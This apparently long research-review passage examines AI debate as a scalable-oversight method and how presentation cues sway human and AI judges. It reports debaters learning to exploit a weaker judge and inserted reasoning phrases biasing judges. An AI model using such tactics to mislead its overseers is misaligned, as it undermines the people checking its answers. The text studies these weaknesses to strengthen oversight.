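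The researchers didn't manipulate style, and they chose judges for their beliefs instead of their knowledge. An epidemiologist might have resisted the consultant far better than either group, but the experiment had no group of experts.

### Scientific subjects that few people know

The unfamiliar subjects Carro and colleagues chose included exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Each judge first picked one of two general statements about a topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had existed or that they had not. The judge then picked one of two statements about a narrower point and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, the judge answered again.

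| Protocol | General belief | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate changed 19 wrong answers to right ones and only 4 right answers to wrong ones, and the overall gain is significant (p = .028). In consultancy, 16 judges changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after debate.

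Debate's advantage is less certain than these gains suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. By a rough calculation, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance, though the difference in gains is harder to explain by chance.

Even after a debate, people with the wrong general belief were right less than half the time. A debate about American policy in the 1970s shows the difficulty they faced. One debater explained that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976, and that an American ban on supersonic flights had kept it off profitable routes. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. This reply may persuade someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew, but a judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss it, however well the debater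 phrases it.

In many debates, subject knowledge would probably protect a judge by supplying a fact that settles the question. The judge would then rely less on the speeches and be less influenced by their style. This is different from being better at telling a sound argument from a well-presented one, and it would not help on a question the judge's knowledge didn't cover.

The experiment couldn't directly test whether knowing the subject protects a judge, because all the judges were non-experts and the researchers didn't give either side a stylistic advantage. The same AI model wrote both sides, with up to 100 words per turn. The researchers wrote the true and false statements without asking specialists to check them, so an expert might occasionally disagree with the answer key.

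### When confidence is a poor guide

If we can't measure what judges know, we might rely on the ones who feel sure. This worked fairly well in the debates by Carro and colleagues. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they answered, including those who later discussed it, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Judges gave 27.6% of these verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right.

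In the detective debates, confidence was a much weaker sign of accuracy. Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence also went with 19% higher odds of having chosen the manipulated side (95% interval 0% to 42%, p = .048). The manipulations may have made judges feel sure as well as changing their minds. If so, keeping only the most confident verdicts would favour the more manipulative debater. But the two experiments used different subjects and different debates, and the link between confidence and choosing the manipulated side is only just significant.

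### Twenty minutes of research after hearing the answer

A judge can also get a belief from the AI itself. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

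Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. A participant who found that one claim in the explanation was true may have taken it as support for the whole answer. In a second wave of the study, a bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent the problem.

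Final accuracy was 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, about the same as GPT-4's own 75%. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have brought both strong and weak researchers to its level of accuracy. This is uncertain with only ten people in the comparison group, but if it is true, a judge's skill matters less once the judge has seen the AI's answer.

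The researchers also asked participants about their experience with medicine, law and invented languages. None of these predicted how much probability people gave to the right answer. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the statistical model estimated a single effect for each kind of experience across all the subjects. A nurse's training might help with questions about surgery, but the model would average that benefit with the nurse's results on contract law and Lojban.

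A reanalysis in the same paper gives better evidence that knowledge matters. In an earlier experiment led by Sam Bowman, people who could consult a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they talked to the chatbot for more than one turn. They suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. If so, knowledge may have helped them answer without weighing the AI's arguments, much as a judge who remembers Concorde can ignore a clever line about bans. As AI models learn more, there will be fewer questions on which a judge has knowledge that the model lacks.

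In the first study, participants deferred less to the model if they read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning it. The half who did so moved towards the model's preferred answer by 1.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 for the other half. From an even start, that means ending up 74% sure of that answer instead of 83%. In an exploratory analysis, those who read the arguments first were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

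### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

The experiments that come closest to testing whether knowing the subject protects a judge did not involve debaters. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and others just restated the finding. Each came in two versions, one with an irrelevant remark about the brain.

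People without training in neuroscience found the explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant remark, especially when the explanation was bad. Students on an introductory neuroscience course did too. Experts did not, and the remark made them less satisfied with the good explanations.

The researchers varied the decoration and compared readers with different levels of expertise, so they could test whether expertise changes the decoration's effect, although they couldn't assign expertise at random. The students' results suggest that a little knowledge may not be enough to protect a judge.

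*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports a similar experiment with mathematics. People with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of the research described in two abstracts, one of which included an extra sentence with a meaningless equation. Readers from fields such as the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the readers who resisted the effect were those who understood the mathematics, not those closest to the subject.

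Knowledge of the subject can also change how length affects persuasion. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) found that longer messages about environmental protection were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the issue. People who could recall more paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

These results are compatible with the detective debates, where expertise did not protect judges. The jargon in those debates was legal and forensic, so lawyers and investigators would be the readers most likely to see through it. Liu and colleagues asked about professional roles, but their analysis of expertise covered only debating, detective fiction and familiarity with bias. A reader who knows detective fiction well may still be unable to tell whether a forensic phrase means anything.

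Unlike the older experiments, a debate also has an opponent who can point out that the equation is meaningless or the neuroscience irrelevant. A lay judge might therefore need less expertise than a lay reader. But the debater who presented the equation can insist that it matters, and a judge who can't follow the mathematics would have to decide which debater sounds more believable.

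## Do language-model judges show the same dependence?

Training a model by debate takes more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will often be another AI model. Model judges also make it easier to test how expertise, source access and time change the effect of presentation. An experimenter can't turn a lay judge into a specialist for an experiment, but can give the same transcript to a weak model and then to a strong one. The model's capability stands in for expertise, and an article in the prompt or a reference answer to compare the candidates with stands in for source access. Time corresponds to the length of the written reasoning before the verdict, or the number of rounds the model reads.

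In the experiments so far, judges that can work out the answer themselves seem to depend less on irrelevant cues. Longer reasoning protects judges less reliably when they lack this ability. But most of this evidence comes from models comparing finished answers, and very little from debates.

### The judges of 2023 and 2024

Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges had several weaknesses in hidden-passage debates. They held a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo as judge favoured the longer ones. This had already confused an earlier test, where debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more often but also wrote much more. The researchers responded with strict word limits. (A 300-word argument also has room for more evidence, so the tournament doesn't isolate the effect of length itself.)

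The judges also changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the weaker judges, did this most. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its choice after a swap and was still more than 98% confident. In the experiments with relabelled quotations, the judges sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified.

Extra rounds of debate did not improve the judges' accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Reading the whole story instead of a debate helped far more, but that comparison doesn't test whether access to the story would have removed GPT-4-Turbo's bias toward long arguments.

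Giving the models practice at judging had mixed results. Up to four worked examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo became a better judge when trained on the right answers to 569 samples from human debates, but a worse one when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

### Hidden articles and open questions

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covers nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five tasks had no article and asked questions in areas such as mathematics, logic and science. The last used images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

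The useful comparison is between a judge who reads a debate and the same judge answering alone, without the article:

| Judge | Debate when an article is hidden | Debate when nothing is hidden (text questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

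Every judge did best on the hidden-article tasks when it could read the article. Capability seems to matter for both the weakest and the strongest judges. The weakest may have been unable to follow the debates, while the strongest had little to learn from copies of itself and could still be misled by the copy arguing for the wrong answer.

The researchers also compared debaters of different skill. The debaters' skill affected the verdicts more when the article was hidden from the judge, perhaps because the judge then had to rely on what they wrote. Skill includes choosing good evidence as well as writing persuasively, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

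Neither substitute for more time significantly improved the judge's accuracy. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered accuracy or had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that weaker judges may have followed their own reasoning over better reasoning in the debate. The experiment predates models trained to reason at length, for which later results are more favourable.

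### A stronger judge for the same transcripts

An appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, comes closest to a clean test of expertise. In the paper's format, a proposer writes an answer and a critic says whether it is right. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the answer without a critic.

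The researchers first had Qwen3.5-35B judge about 970 programming problems, then had the larger Qwen3.5-122B judge the same transcripts. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| What the judge saw | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
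| The answer and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The larger judge did much better than the smaller one without a critic, but no better with one. It could check a program itself, so it didn't need most of the help that the smaller judge had needed, and the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about three. But the researchers didn't vary the style of the speeches, so we can't tell whether style influenced the larger judge less.

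Their main experiment tests five pairs of debaters and judges on programming and on visual logic puzzles. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how judges used the critic, and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
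| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often summarised what the critic had written without checking it. gpt-oss-20B checked in 16% of the reviewed verdicts when it had only the critic's opening to read, compared with 67% when it saw the answer alone.

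A judge that stops checking when a second speaker appears should be easily swayed by a confident tone, since it has nothing else to judge by. This is an inference, because the experiment measured checking and accuracy but not the effect of tone. There are also only five pairs, and both conditions fail together in the last two, so we can't tell which condition matters more.

Telling a judge to do its own checking can lower its score. The original instructions required the smaller Qwen judge to work through an example and treat the proposer's defence as biased. Removing these and two related instructions raised its score in consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774. In a sample of debates where it had wrongly overruled both speakers, the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. The change hardly affected the larger judge, so extra checking seems risky mainly for a judge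 that can't do it well.

### Judges that already know most of the answers

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, using the same set of scientific and technical claims on which debate had improved people's accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). The two judges had nearly the same accuracy before the debate, so their initial accuracy can't explain why one improved and the other got worse.

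Both model judges started with far more knowledge than the human judges. A judge that is already right 85% of the time can lose much more accuracy from a debate than it can gain. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't vary style, so it isn't evidence that good writing led the model to abandon correct answers.

Another approach for judges who can't follow an argument is to give them less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debate version, each model defended its first answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for exactly where they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

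Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after the cooperative discussions, 57.0% with two advisers who did not interact, and 49.2% after the debates. For one pair of advisers, the researchers compared judges of different strength. The weakest did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. This fits the idea that following a dispute takes ability, and that judges without it do no better than chance.

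In the cooperative format, the advisers mostly settle the answer before the judge sees it. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this part of the analysis, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Trusting the more accurate adviser would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the judges achieved. A judge that only approves an agreed answer is hard to sway by style, but the advisers may sway each other. Of GPT-4o's recorded moves, 36% were from the right answer to the wrong one. The researchers also assume that the advisers are honestly looking for the truth, which an oversight system can't take for granted.

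### Reasoning before the verdict

The most direct tests of time's effect compare one judge, or two closely related ones, with and without extended reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 3 models compare pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks the better answer in each pair. These models can either answer at once or reason in writing first.

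In one test, another model made the worse answer longer. The four-billion-parameter judge kept its original verdict in 73.9% of cases without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On difficult chat questions, reasoning raised the figure from 59.5% to 71.9%. It also raised the judge's consistency when the answers swapped places, from 83.4% to 91.3%.

This looks like moderation by time, with the effect of padding falling by more than a third, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, and the published rates don't subtract these changes. If reasoning only makes the model more consistent, the rates will improve even if the model is no more resistant to padding. Second, the researchers padded only the worse answer but counted every change of verdict, so a judge that moved away from the padded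 answer would look as inconsistent as one that moved towards it.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without any cue. They also tested padding and fake citations on both the better and the worse answer. They compared seven ordinary AI judges with eight typed decision models, which are the closest thing to judges with no time to think because they return a probability for each option without writing anything.

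The typed decision models showed more bias than the ordinary 2026 judges, which wrote a short explanation before each verdict. All eight typed models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. The ordinary judges hardly did, a clear improvement on the judges used by Khan and colleagues. The explanations may not be the cause of the difference, because the typed models were also trained differently.

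The probabilities that model judges give help explain why their verdicts change. Most cues mainly reversed verdicts in which the model had low confidence, as we would expect if a cue shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. Suppose a cue lowers the log-odds of answer A by 0.5. A judge that gave A a 55% chance now gives it 43% and switches, while one that gave it 95% now gives it 92% and keeps its verdict. Reasoning could therefore make verdicts more stable by raising the judge's confidence in the right answer, even if the cue still shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

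### Where a judge can calculate the answer

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these possibilities. The judges answered multiple-choice questions with ten options, first as written and then with a statement that lent false authority to a wrong option. Two of the models reason at length, and each has a closely related model that doesn't. The table gives accuracy without and with the added statement.

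| Judge | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% → 33% | 51% → 20% | 67% → 49% | 78% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 94% → 91% | 91% → 78% | 69% → 52% | 82% → 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41% → 29% | 40% → 20% | 69% → 52% | 76% → 70% |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 57% → 38% | 40% → 38% | 61% → 29% | 71% → 45% |

In mathematics, the false authority lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 27 points and DeepSeek-R1's by only three. R1 lost less partly because it started near the ceiling, but a difference remains on the log-odds scale, where the drop was 1.11 for V3 and 0.44 for R1. In chemistry, the drops were 1.43 and 1.05. In history and psychology, where reasoning had hardly raised the starting accuracy, the two models lost almost exactly the same amount.

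The pattern suggests that reasoning helps a judge resist a cue when the judge can use it to derive the answer. For example, a model can recalculate a sum but can't work out a historical date it never learned. The second pair of models gives reason for caution, because R1-70b, which its developers made by training Llama 3.3 to reason like R1, lost more than Llama 3.3 in every subject except chemistry. The models in each pair also differ in more than the length of their reasoning, and an appeal to authority is a claim about evidence as well as a stylistic choice.

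Reasoning can also create a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models favour the later one. A debater could use such phrases to appear to think carefully without doing so.

### Cues that count against the speaker

AI judges sometimes penalize features that a debater might expect to impress them. Wang and colleagues found that adding false authority to the worse answer raised judges' average accuracy from 66% to 74% on one set of ordinary user questions. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of newer judges. When a fabricated citation changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the answer with the citation 89% of the time. For verdicts changed by an emotional rewrite, the judge moved away from the rewritten answer 97% of the time.

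It is sensible for a judge to distrust a fake citation, but marking an answer down for its tone is still a presentation effect, and it can do just as much damage as marking one up. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. If they had rewritten only the worse answer this way, they would have seen almost nothing wrong.

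### A reference answer in the prompt

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the candidates with, much as the story does in a reading task. Jayarao and colleagues tested this too, using references written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are simple averages over the four parts of the benchmark:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Neither | Reference answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
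| 0.6 billion | 51.9% | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 70.9% | 77.9% |
| 4 billion | 79.1% | 85.3% | 89.7% |

The reference helped the largest judge by about six points, the middle one by three and the smallest not at all. Access to good information apparently helps only judges that can use it.

The effect of a reference also depends on how the judge uses it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found only modest gains from earlier prompts, which supplied a reference with little guidance. Under its own prompt, the judge must pick the answer closer to the reference in quality and content. This could reduce the effect of style by giving the judge a better standard. But if the judge also compares length and tone, it may prefer whichever answer is written more like the reference.

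No known experiment has settled this question by measuring a length, tone or authority bias in the same judge with and without a reference answer. Jayarao and colleagues could have done so, since they tested padding and references on the same models, but they measured only accuracy when the judges had references. A similar test in debate would also be inexpensive. AI judges could read Liu and colleagues' manipulated detective debates with and without the story, and with reasoning on and off, though researchers would need new versions of the debates that AI models hadn't screened.

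### Debaters that learn the judge's weaknesses

A fixed set of padded answers may understate the problem, because a debater in training can search for whatever persuades its judge. Carro and colleagues describe two relevant studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries might reduce the risk.

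Taking a majority vote can correct random errors, but not a bias that all the judges share, such as one toward long speeches. Khan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, which removed 19% of its errors, presumably the more random ones. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, some with identical judges and some with a mix, and found no significant gain in accuracy from any of them. They didn't test the panels against debaters trained to exploit a judge, so the theoretical proposal remains open.

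### How far AI judges can stand in for people

A model may have memorized the text that an experimenter thinks is hidden from it. The stories in Khan and colleagues' debates come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books that are mostly out of copyright, and probably appeared in the training data of many models. GPT-4-Turbo did no better than guessing when it saw only the question and the two answers, so it couldn't recall which was right from those alone. But a quotation might prompt a model to recall a story when the question alone did not, and newer models may have memorized more. If so, a judge that seems to resist style without access to the source may be recalling the source from its training data.

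Human and AI judges also differ in which debaters they find persuasive. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 as much more persuasive than GPT-3.5, by 139 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. When people judged debates by the same two models, the two did almost equally well. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its abilities would suggest. They suspect that models prefer writing from their own family, a bias that human judges don't have.

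Results from one AI judge are weak evidence about another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias towards length varies by model family, so a correction that works for one company's models may fail for another's. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges and 507 from people, but the AI verdicts came from only a few models. Thousands of verdicts from the same model give a precise estimate of its habits but little evidence of how much judges differ.

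## Is the information asymmetry itself what makes presentation decisive?

The judges of the detective debates knew only what the debaters told them, and style changed many of their verdicts. The information asymmetry is a plausible cause. If it is the cause, presentation should stop mattering once a judge can see what the debaters see, but no known experiment has tested this. Even if an experiment found that style changed fewer verdicts among judges who had access to the source, researchers would still have to work out why. There are at least three possible reasons, with different implications for how to run a debate.

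### Why style might change fewer verdicts

Access to the source may lead judges to give style less weight. A judge who can't check an alibi might take a confident tone as a sign that the alibi is real, but stop doing so once they can read the story. If so, the asymmetry itself is what makes presentation decisive, and access would make judges less easily swayed by style even on questions that the source leaves open.

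Style may instead influence judges who can read the source as much as it influences other judges, but rarely change their verdict because the source gives them stronger evidence. Someone who has read that a suspect was on stage when the trophy vanished may still be impressed by the accuser's jargon, but not enough to convict the suspect. Access would then help only when the source nearly settles the question, but people need debate most for questions that are hard to settle.

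Or judges with the source may skip the speeches, as some judges in the single-turn experiment did, and miss the good explanations along with the jargon.

| If judges with the source... | Presentation effect in points | Push from style, in log-odds | Push from a good explanation, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| give style less weight | Smaller | Smaller | Unchanged |
| have nearly settled on an answer | Smaller | Unchanged | Unchanged |
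| skip the speeches | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller by the same proportion |

The percentage-point column is the same in every row, so an experimenter who measures only percentage points can't tell these possibilities apart. More than one of them may be true.

### The same push at 50% and at 90%

Liu and colleagues estimated that their manipulations pushed the log-odds of a verdict by 0.366 towards the manipulated side. Take a judge who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing the right answer, which is a log-odds of zero. With the manipulation on the right side, the log-odds rise to 0.366 and the chance of a correct verdict becomes

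1 / (1 + e^(−0.366)) = 59.0%.

With the manipulation on the wrong side, the chance falls to 41.0%. The presentation effect is half the gap, or 9.0 points.

A judge with a 90% chance of being right starts at log-odds of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197. The same push moves the log-odds up to 2.563 or down to 1.831, which gives a 92.8% or 86.2% chance of a correct verdict. Half the gap between the two is now only 3.3 percentage points.

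| Chance of a correct verdict without the manipulation | Manipulation on the right side | Manipulation on the wrong side | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 9.0 points |
| 70% | 77.1% | 61.8% | 7.6 points |
| 90% | 92.8% | 86.2% | 3.3 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0.4 points |

These judges give style the same weight in every row, even though presentation has an effect of 9.0 points without the source and 3.3 points with it. A smaller percentage-point effect among informed judges therefore doesn't prove that they discount style. An experimenter who saw only the two effects might still report that access removes nearly two thirds of presentation's influence.

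Judges in hidden-passage debates start near 50%, close to the top row of the table. In 97% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probability was between 35% and 65%. Judges' confidence varies much more by the end. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. A push of 0.366 in log-odds would shift accuracy by about 6.5 points among the less confident verdicts and two points among the rest, so most of the changed verdicts would come from the less confident third.

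This mixture can mislead anyone who compares groups on the log-odds scale instead. Suppose that reading the story gives 80 of 100 judges a 99% chance of choosing the right answer and leaves the other 20 at 50%. If style shifts every judge's log-odds by 0.366 towards the side it favours, the group will be right 91.3% of the time when style favours the right side and 87.0% when it favours the wrong one. Fitting the usual model to those totals gives a shift of only 0.22. The experimenter would conclude that access had cut the weight of style by 40%, although no judge's weight had changed. Asking each judge for a probability instead of just a choice would help to avoid this mistake.

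A judge can also reach consistent verdicts without access to the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Liu and colleagues used to screen the detective debates, chose the real culprit in all 17 versions of the quarterback debate and the innocent suspect in all 17 versions of the briefcase debate. It had no access to the stories in either case, unless it remembered them from its training.

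Near ties can't fully explain why presentation is decisive, at least for AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict with more than 98% confidence in 25% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Moving from 98% for one answer to 98% for the other takes a change of 7.8 in log-odds, or a push of 3.9 each way, more than ten times the push in the detective debates. Model judges' stated probabilities are often too extreme, but these judges didn't rate the two answers as close.

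### Evidence that the asymmetry matters

The best direct evidence from people concerns the position of the answers, which is almost purely a matter of presentation. Khan and colleagues randomised which answer appeared as A and which as B. Position made little difference to people's accuracy when they read a debate, but notably more when they saw only the question and the two answers.

People with less to go on seem to rely more on an irrelevant cue, but we would expect the same result if the cue had equal weight for both groups. The number of verdicts that a small push can change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct verdict. That gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for people without a debate and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106 for people with one, so the same push towards answer A would change about 2.3 times as many verdicts without a debate.

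The comparison has other weaknesses. The people who saw no debate answered a separate batch of questions three weeks later. The researchers show the difference in position bias on a chart but report no test of it. Neither group could read the story, so the comparison measures the effect of having arguments and quotations, not of having the source.

Speaking order may also have affected judgments in the detective debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. If speaking first caused the whole gap, its presentation effect would be about 11 points, or half the gap, which is larger than the effect of the style manipulations. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%.

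However, the debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two, so comparing the speaking orders also means comparing different stories. People who had read the stories chose the culprit over the innocent rival about 69% of the time in the first pair and 72% in the second, so the second pair doesn't seem harder for someone with the source. This makes it somewhat more plausible that speaking first helped, but the debaters may also have had better material in some stories than in others.

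A judge without the source also has trouble with false claims, however plainly a debater words them. Khan and colleagues warn that a debater who can't produce verified evidence can't easily disprove an invented plot. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't tell a fabrication from a true answer, adding a second supervisor to check the first doesn't help, because everything the second sees comes from the same text. This limit doesn't apply to a supervisor who goes back to the original document or receives extra records, such as a log of what the model looked up.

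This suggests that letting the judge read the source can do something that adding judges can't. But the argument doesn't apply to an opposing debater who has read the source, because that debater adds information that was not in the first speech, even if the judge has to decide whether to believe it.

### Evidence that the asymmetry isn't the whole explanation

Parrish and colleagues found that judges with the passage open still chose longer arguments slightly more often, which suggests that presentation doesn't work only on judges who can't check anything. But these judges had only 90 seconds, too little time to read a 5,000-word passage, so much of the information asymmetry remained.

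Tasks where the judge sees everything provide better evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that on programming and logic tasks, judges became more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when a proposer defended it without a critic (consultancy). In the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding a critic reduced the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Judges saw the whole problem with or without the critic, so their mistakes in consultancy didn't come from a hidden text. They may have come from a gap in ability, which more documents would not close.

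In some early tests, Khan and colleagues also removed the asymmetry by having GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten public benchmarks. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge was less accurate than a single model working alone. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, since the researchers took the best result from several ways of using the single model. The judge's lower accuracy counts against the idea that informed judges ignore the speeches, because a judge that ignored them should do about as well as it does alone. The arguments apparently made a fully informed judge less accurate, although we can't tell how much of this was due to style.

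People with the passage open still seem to pay some attention to the supporting material. About a tenth of the tasks in the single-turn experiment were catch trials. When judges had snippets or arguments, Parrish and colleagues made these trials by pairing the wrong answer with some material from a different question. The median judge got 88.9% of all catch trials right, a much higher share than on ordinary questions. Judges may have noticed only the mismatched snippets, so this result is weak evidence of how closely they read the arguments.

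An informed opponent may also protect a judge who never sees the source, as debate's advantage over consultancy suggests. In *Cross Examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2021) model a similar situation mathematically, with two opposed parties who search for evidence and choose which pieces to show an uninformed decision maker. In one version of the model, each party can also question the other's report. This can reveal that the other party withheld evidence, so the decision maker can allow for the omission without knowing what was withheld. Similarly, a debate judge who learns that a quotation stops just before an inconvenient sentence can allow for the omission without having read that sentence.

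### When competition makes up for ignorance

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) had already asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their paper try to influence a decision maker by providing verifiable information, so they can't fake a fact but may prefer to withhold it.

They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. For example, a judge might know that a consultant has read the whole story and would quote any line that supported its answer. If the consultant quotes no such line, the judge can infer that none exists. An unsophisticated or poorly informed judge will miss this, and competition generally isn't enough to make up for that.

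When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce the decision maker's need for both prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

Suppose a debate has two possible answers, A and B, and the judge is about to choose B although A is right. The debater for A will otherwise lose, so they have a strong reason to reveal a verifiable fact that would change the verdict. The judge only has to recognise the fact when it appears, without knowing the story beforehand or guessing what either side is hiding. In consultancy, a consultant arguing for B has no reason to mention the fact, and nobody else is there to do so.

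If this reasoning carried over completely, the asymmetry would hardly matter in debate. Some of its conditions hold better than others.

Debaters' interests are usually completely opposed. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so a debater could raise their score only by lowering the other's. The interests of the proposer and critic in the programming study are less opposed, because the critic may agree with the proposer and they can win or lose together.

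Judges can verify only part of the information. Quotation checkers check the quoted words but not the prose around them, and the judges of the detective debates had no checker. Some true claims also have no short proof, since no single quotation can show that a story never mentions something.

The honest debater also has to find the decisive fact and have room to present it. Khan and colleagues' debaters often failed to find it. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote only 250 characters per turn, which may be too little to show both a remark and who made it.

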